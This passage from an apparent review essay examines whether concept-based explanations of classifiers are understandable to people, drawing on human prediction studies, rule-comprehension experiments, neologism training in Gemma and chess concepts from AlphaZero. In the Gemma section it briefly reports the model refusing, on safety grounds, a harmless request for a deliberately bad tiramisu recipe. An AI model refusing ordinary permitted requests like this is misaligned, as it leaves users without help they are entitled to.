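Participants also rated ConEx's sets of concepts for ten classes on a ten-point scale, giving them 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class. These ratings measure how much people liked the concepts. Because a language model had proposed the attributes as descriptions of the class, people would probably have found them fitting even if the classifier ignored them. The study did not ask anyone to predict the classifier's output.

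Other studies test more directly whether a concept fits a word people know. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026), 32 participants judged whether a highlighted region was a meaningful part of a named object, such as the tyres of a car. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 respondents first saw examples of interpretable and uninterpretable concepts, with reasons, so their later judgements depended partly on a standard they had just learned.

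### Predicting the classifier

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the case to get a different output, for example by widening the joint space until the model no longer classifies a knee as severe.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a forward simulation study with 1,150 people. Each participant had three short training sessions with five images and the classifier's predictions for them. Most participants also saw a feature attribution map for each image. After each session, all participants predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps because a map can give away the answer without explaining it, for example by encoding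 the predicted class.

Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would make mistakes.

Fel and colleagues later ran the same tests with concepts from ACE and CRAFT and compared the results with the earlier scores. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three sessions. For each task, "best attribution map" refers to the most successful of six methods.

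| Shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best attribution map | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts with maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Concepts alone did about as well as the best attribution map on the first two tasks. The clearest gain came from showing people both what the concepts were and where they appeared, but this gain was large only for huskies and wolves. These results support using concepts together with maps, but not the claim that concepts are generally better.

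No explanation helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggested that maps fail there because they show where to look but not what to look for. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But CRAFT is meant to show what to look for, and people who saw its concepts did worse than people who saw only predictions. Either its concepts didn't capture the difference between the classes, or people couldn't apply them to new foxes.

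Colin and colleagues also found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, the more faithful maps were slightly less useful.

In the husky task, people already know what snow is, and they learn during the session that the classifier relies on it. This is close to what semantic interpretability requires. In the leaf task, they may learn to spot a pattern of veins that they have no word for. A botanist might have a word for it, but no botanists were tested in the experiment.

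More recent studies vary the design. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict a simulated AI's decisions from heat maps that overlapped with the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers had set the AI's rule, so they knew exactly how wrong each map was. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a text classifier's output and rated its explanations, so the researchers could compare their accuracy with their ratings. But people could see the explanations while predicting, which Colin and colleagues had deliberately prevented. *ConSim* (2025) automates the test by replacing people with language models. This is much cheaper, but a language model can probably interpret "intraepithelial", so its success is weak evidence that a patient would understand the explanation.

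### How many familiar concepts people can use

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people generally find concept-based explanations informative and easy to interpret. It also cites several studies as evidence that these explanations help people predict what a model will do. One of them, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), reports less encouraging results than the citation suggests.

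Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 125 people on everyday concepts such as "bed" and "armchair". Participants looked at photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see. A program then added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score four possible scenes. In one explanation of "bedroom", for example, a bed adds 4.2 and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The prediction counted as correct if the highest-scoring scene was the one the classifier had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

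| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all the explanations may have helped, but concepts had little advantage over examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the dataset's concept labels led to the classifier's answer, so anyone whose ticks matched those labels would have been right every time. Participants fell 35 percentage points short of that because their ticks differed from the labels. Some of these differences were probably oversights, but others may have been differences in usage, such as whether a low stool counts as an "ottoman". This is direct evidence that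 knowing a word doesn't ensure that someone will apply it as the dataset does.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. Their evidence for that limit is mostly about preference. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths and accuracies, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. But participants' predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and no one made predictions with more than 32.

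An explanation can also depend heavily on the dataset used to produce it, even if people understand every word. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with concept labels from two parts of the Broden collection. One explanation of "cornfield" used the concepts of fields, plants and sky, while the other used tyres, sky and dogs. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset, such as "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other for the same unit. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents caused these discrepancies, since dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using images similar to the classifier's training images.

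Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a measure of detection where 100% is perfect, the median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and one explanation of it cited toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) and countertops (12.6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such explanations are unlikely to be correct, because a model that can barely detect showers probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the explanations, but a network might still combine several unreliable signs into a reliable decision.

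### Family relations and invented chemistry

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people can apply it from memory to classify new cases, after studying it briefly. They call a term "public" if everyone in the group already knows it and "private" if not. This lets them change how familiar the terms are without changing the structure of the rules.

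In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had studied the programming language Prolog read rules for four family relations. The rules didn't name the relations. For "grandparent", they defined a relation *p* that holds between two people if one can get from the first to the second in two steps, each of which is "father" or "mother". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", while others saw "q1" and "q2". The students then answered seven questions, such as whether *p* holds between Bill and Bob.

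Average scores were higher with the familiar words for all four relations, although the difference was clearly significant only for "grandfather". Both versions had the same number of rules and conditions, so counting them could not have predicted this result. However, the unfamiliar version also replaced people's names with two-letter codes, which may explain part of the difference. The procedure also departed from the definition of comprehensibility by showing the rules again with the first question.

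Students who could say what *p* meant answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for students who gave a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name before they answered didn't generally help, so naming may be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

In the second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" rules as chemistry. A pair of substances was "exothermic" if a chain of two reactions, each of type q1 or q2, led from one to the other. They asked 22 students to work out the rules from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, then 5.24 after seeing rules that a program had learned. Another 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

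The rules probably helped less than the improvement from 1.76 to 5.24 suggests. Random answers would have averaged about 3, so many students must have chosen "don't know" before they saw the rules. Even so, both groups did better than guessing once they had the rules. Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which requires a program to teach people something that improves their performance beyond what they achieve by studying the data alone.

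The first experiment is more relevant to semantic interpretability because the students already had the concept "grandparent", and many recognised it even though it was labelled *p*. In the second, they learned to apply a definition of "exothermic" unrelated to its meaning in chemistry, which is that a reaction releases heat. They could follow the rules without connecting them to anything they knew about chemistry.

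### Rules that people prefer

People may also prefer rules for reasons unrelated to how well they can apply them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes comprehensibility, in roughly Muggleton and colleagues' sense, from plausibility, which is how likely a user is to accept a rule. The researchers collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in five experiments.

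In the first study, participants compared a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible. For example, one rule might classify a mushroom as edible because of its smell, and the other because it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The table shows the correlation between participants' preferences and rule length. A positive number means that they tended to prefer the longer rule.

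| Subject | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 |
| Films | −0.01 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 |

Only the last two correlations were statistically significant, so people had no general preference for shorter rules and sometimes preferred longer ones.

Some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, but in a rule, each condition added with "and" narrows the group. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms, adding screening questions to test whether people understood this. The share who failed the screening rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28).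 The stricter screening may also have selected more careful readers, so misreading "and" may not explain the whole change.

In another experiment, participants learned how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. They tended to prefer rules that were right more often (0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference (−0.08). In one pair, a rule that was right 52% of the time covered 995 films, while a rule that was right 53% of the time covered only 55, which is much weaker evidence.

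These results are compatible with those of Muggleton and colleagues, because these participants did not have to apply the rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models. They also cite Kononenko's finding that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute. A developer who asked those experts only which explanation they preferred would not learn which one they could use correctly.

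## Must the concepts be ones people already have?

The students who learned Muggleton and colleagues' disguised "exothermic" rule could use a concept they hadn't had before the session. If people can learn concepts this way, a developer could explain a classifier by teaching its users new concepts instead of translating everything into familiar ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that understanding AI requires people to learn new concepts.

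### The argument for new words

Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts that the other lacks, and even concepts that seem to match turn out to differ on closer inspection.
2. To understand or control a machine, people must communicate with it about these concepts, so they need ways to refer to them.
3. Existing words stand for human concepts, so people who use them for a machine's concepts will misunderstand it.
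4. People therefore need new words, both to teach human concepts to machines and to name the machines' own.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and no one has yet explained it by a general principle. Freiesleben also suspects that most useful concepts are non-human. Human and machine concepts can still overlap a lot. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

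The claim that familiar words mislead is easier to support. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment. If the outer-side "bone spurs" in Irfan and colleagues' knee grader had carried a similar label, the radiologist would have known that the meaning differed from hers, but not how it differed.

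The weakest step in the argument is from lacking a word to needing one. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if only at length, but they argue that long descriptions stifle communication. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words for concepts that come up often, but it doesn't support their title's claim that existing vocabulary is insufficient, because "a bony growth at the margin of a joint" explains a single decision as well as "osteophyte" does.

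They also consider the objection that machines' concepts will converge on human ones as models grow. They answer that a system that outperforms people will widen the gap, since people don't yet know how to do what it does. This doesn't always follow, because a chess program can win by calculating further ahead with concepts its opponent shares.

### Teaching a language model a new word

Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a language model's vocabulary by creating a new list of numbers to represent it. They put the word into otherwise ordinary instructions and adjust only those numbers until the model favours the desired answers over others. Nothing else in the model changes, so without the word it behaves exactly as before.

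They tried this on a small model, Gemma 2B, by replacing "ensure" with a new word in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The model never met the length limits on the test instructions when they used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

Another new word stood for variety, and the test was whether it helped Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Without the new word, Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7 and had only about a 20% chance after 100 guesses. The word raised its chances sharply.

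Both experiments taught the model something people already have words for. They show that ordinary instructions can fail to control a small model, not that people lack the vocabulary to understand it.

A third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. When they used the word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The new word helped to reveal that Gemma gave low ratings to refusals, but the ordinary word "refusal" is enough to state that finding.

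### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by training new words for seven concepts in a later Gemma model and asking the model to describe them. They then replaced each new word in the instructions with a description or a synonym to see whether this changed the answers in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version of the instructions closed. A second model wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire.

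| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, descriptions in existing words worked nearly as well as the new words, while single synonyms did much worse. This fits the concession that existing vocabulary is often sufficient if one can use enough words.

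However, the test measures how a model responds to a description, not how a person understands it, and a familiar word can mean something different to a model. In an earlier trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief". Gemma also offered "detailed" as a synonym for its word for long answers, which most people would accept, but asking for a "detailed" answer made its answers slightly shorter than usual.

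One of the new words in the follow-up described answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the instructions contained five examples instead. A user can therefore request a property with a new word without learning what the property is. However, no one tested whether people could recognise such answers.

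### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. They looked for the concepts in three steps:

1. They compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with one that it rejected, and looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero numbers as possible, that satisfies

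   v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

   where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's representations of the positions in the chosen and rejected sequences. If these are (4, 1) and (2, 3), for example, the direction (1, 0) gives them scores of 4 and 2, so it qualifies.
2. They checked whether a weaker player could learn the concept. The player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
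3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The last step tests novelty only indirectly. Grandmasters might know an idea that rarely appears in their games, for instance because their opponents prevent it.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

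| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error that Schut and colleagues report as 0.12. That seems too small, because whole-number changes in this pattern give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but it is much less certain than reported.

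The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to expect counterintuitive moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think players at this level already look for such moves. They had ruled out general improvement in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

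In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen later. Chess players have words for all of these steps, so the combination was what was new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards.

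This is some evidence that people can learn to act on a machine's concepts, but not that they need new words to do so. The grandmasters learned from examples and never saw a name for any concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept in this puzzle, but accept that their description may miss the concept's depth and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. A grandmaster who had learned the concept could therefore choose the right move more often without being able to tell a colleague why. A new word would be most useful after the players had learned the concept, because they would then have something to attach it to.

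### Success with features that no one can name

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that scientists may routinely face this situation. Boge uses the term "functional concept proxy" for something in a network that functions like a concept in some tasks but not in others. For example, a network learned to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when researchers removed the information about the particle's mass from the data. The network had evidently used something that worked like the concept of mass. But Boge doubts that it had the concept itself, because it had nothing corresponding to "particle" or "decay" to connect it with.

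A network can also succeed for bad reasons. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unintended cues. A knee classifier that relies on a technician's marker has the same fault. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem", by contrast, a network relies on a feature that works well on new data too, but that people have no concept for. People can then use the network's predictions without understanding why those predictions are right.

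Boge's examples can't show how common this is, because they involve features that people already understood. SciNet, a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum, had three units in its narrowest layer. One tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. Researchers could tell what the units tracked only because they already knew which quantities to plot them against. Boge accepts that nothing about networks makes the problem inevitable.

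Kieval's abstract for a philosophy of science conference, *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), describes a related problem with models that find patterns without labeled examples. Kieval calls a model semantically opaque when scientists can translate its output into their concepts only by relying on theoretical assumptions about the same subject they are using the model to investigate.

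Suppose researchers want to know whether knee osteoarthritis is one disease or several, and a model sorts unlabeled X-rays into three groups. If they describe the groups by the signs on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, they may call them "early", "moderate" and "severe". But these names assume that the groups are stages of one disease, and the researchers wanted to find out whether they are. The abstract argues that explainable AI techniques are not well suited to this problem. TCAV and network dissection, for example, require someone to supply the candidate concepts first. A radiologist who uses a model to apply the existing scale doesn't have this problem, because she isn't testing the scale.

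The term isn't settled. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, use "semantic opacity" for one of the three kinds of opacity they distinguish. Champion considers arguments that the theory needed to design and interpret a model strongly limits how novel its findings can be, and concludes that they set too restrictive a standard. If Champion is right, the researchers could start with the existing signs and still find a reason to revise them.

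### When a familiar word is good enough

A radiologist with a patient waiting can't study fifty examples of a new concept before she reads an explanation. She may also need less precision than a researcher does. Facchini and Termine argue that what counts as opacity depends on context and the user's purposes, so an approximate translation might be enough for one decision but not for another.

Suppose a model predicts which knees will get worse, and relies on a fine texture in the bone that radiology has no word for. The nearest familiar term is "sclerosis". In 100 knees, the two overlap as follows:

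| | Sclerosis | No sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Texture present** | 32 | 8 |
| **Texture absent** | 6 | 54 |

Sclerosis and the texture are either both present or both absent in 86 of the 100 knees. But if the software writes "because of sclerosis" for all 40 knees with the texture, it cites a sign that isn't there in 8 of them, and the radiologist might then dismiss a correct warning. Even in the other 32, the model's reason is the texture, and sclerosis only accompanies it.

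This may be tolerable if she is deciding whether to repeat the X-ray in a year, but not if she is deciding whether to operate. Sullivan similarly argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that, in science, the riskier it is to be wrong, the more transparent a model needs to be and the more thoroughly researchers should check it against the world.

A new word for the texture would avoid the false explanations only if radiologists used it for the same knees as the model. A developer could test this by training radiologists on examples and comparing their labels with the model's on 100 new X-rays. If the labels matched on 88, the new word would be barely better than "sclerosis", which matches on 86 without any training. If they matched on 97, the word would probably be worth learning. The developer should also check that the texture is a property of the bone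 and not of a particular X-ray machine.

Even then, the radiologist would learn less from the new word than from a familiar one. She knows what sclerosis is and how it relates to other signs, but at first she would know only what the texture looks like and that it predicts deterioration.

### A fixed vocabulary or a growing one

Semantic interpretability requires concepts that the user understands by the time she receives the explanation, so she can learn new ones beforehand. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also leave room for this, since they exclude only terms that don't yet have a meaning in the domain. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether to measure semantic interpretability against a fixed vocabulary or one that can grow, and about who should adapt.

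With a fixed vocabulary, any radiologist can check an explanation immediately, and a hospital can compare different models by the same standard. But the developer has to decide how to handle the texture, which the model uses but the vocabulary doesn't name. Barring the model from using it would make the predictions less accurate. Calling it "sclerosis" would make some explanations false. Reporting it as an unnamed contribution would be honest, but would leave part of the decision unexplained.

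If the vocabulary can grow, the model can keep using the texture, and radiologists may learn something about knees. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, suggests that doctors who learned the rationale behind an AI system's diagnoses could use it to make advances of their own. But every new word requires training and testing, and surgeons, patients and radiologists at other hospitals won't know it unless someone teaches them too. If the developer retrains the model, the feature may change while the word stays the same.

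A growing vocabulary also makes interpretability too easy to claim. A developer could name a network's 500 units "texture 1" to "texture 500" and then accurately describe every decision in those terms. This would be no more informative than describing an X-ray as "one that the network calls severe". A new word should therefore count only for people who have shown that they can apply it to new cases as the model does.

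On this view, Hewitt and colleagues are right that the vocabulary can grow, but coining a word doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable. The texture model could be interpretable to a radiologist who has learned to recognise the texture, but only partly interpretable to a colleague who takes over her patients and hasn't learned it. A developer who calls the model interpretable should therefore say which words the explanations use and who has learned them.
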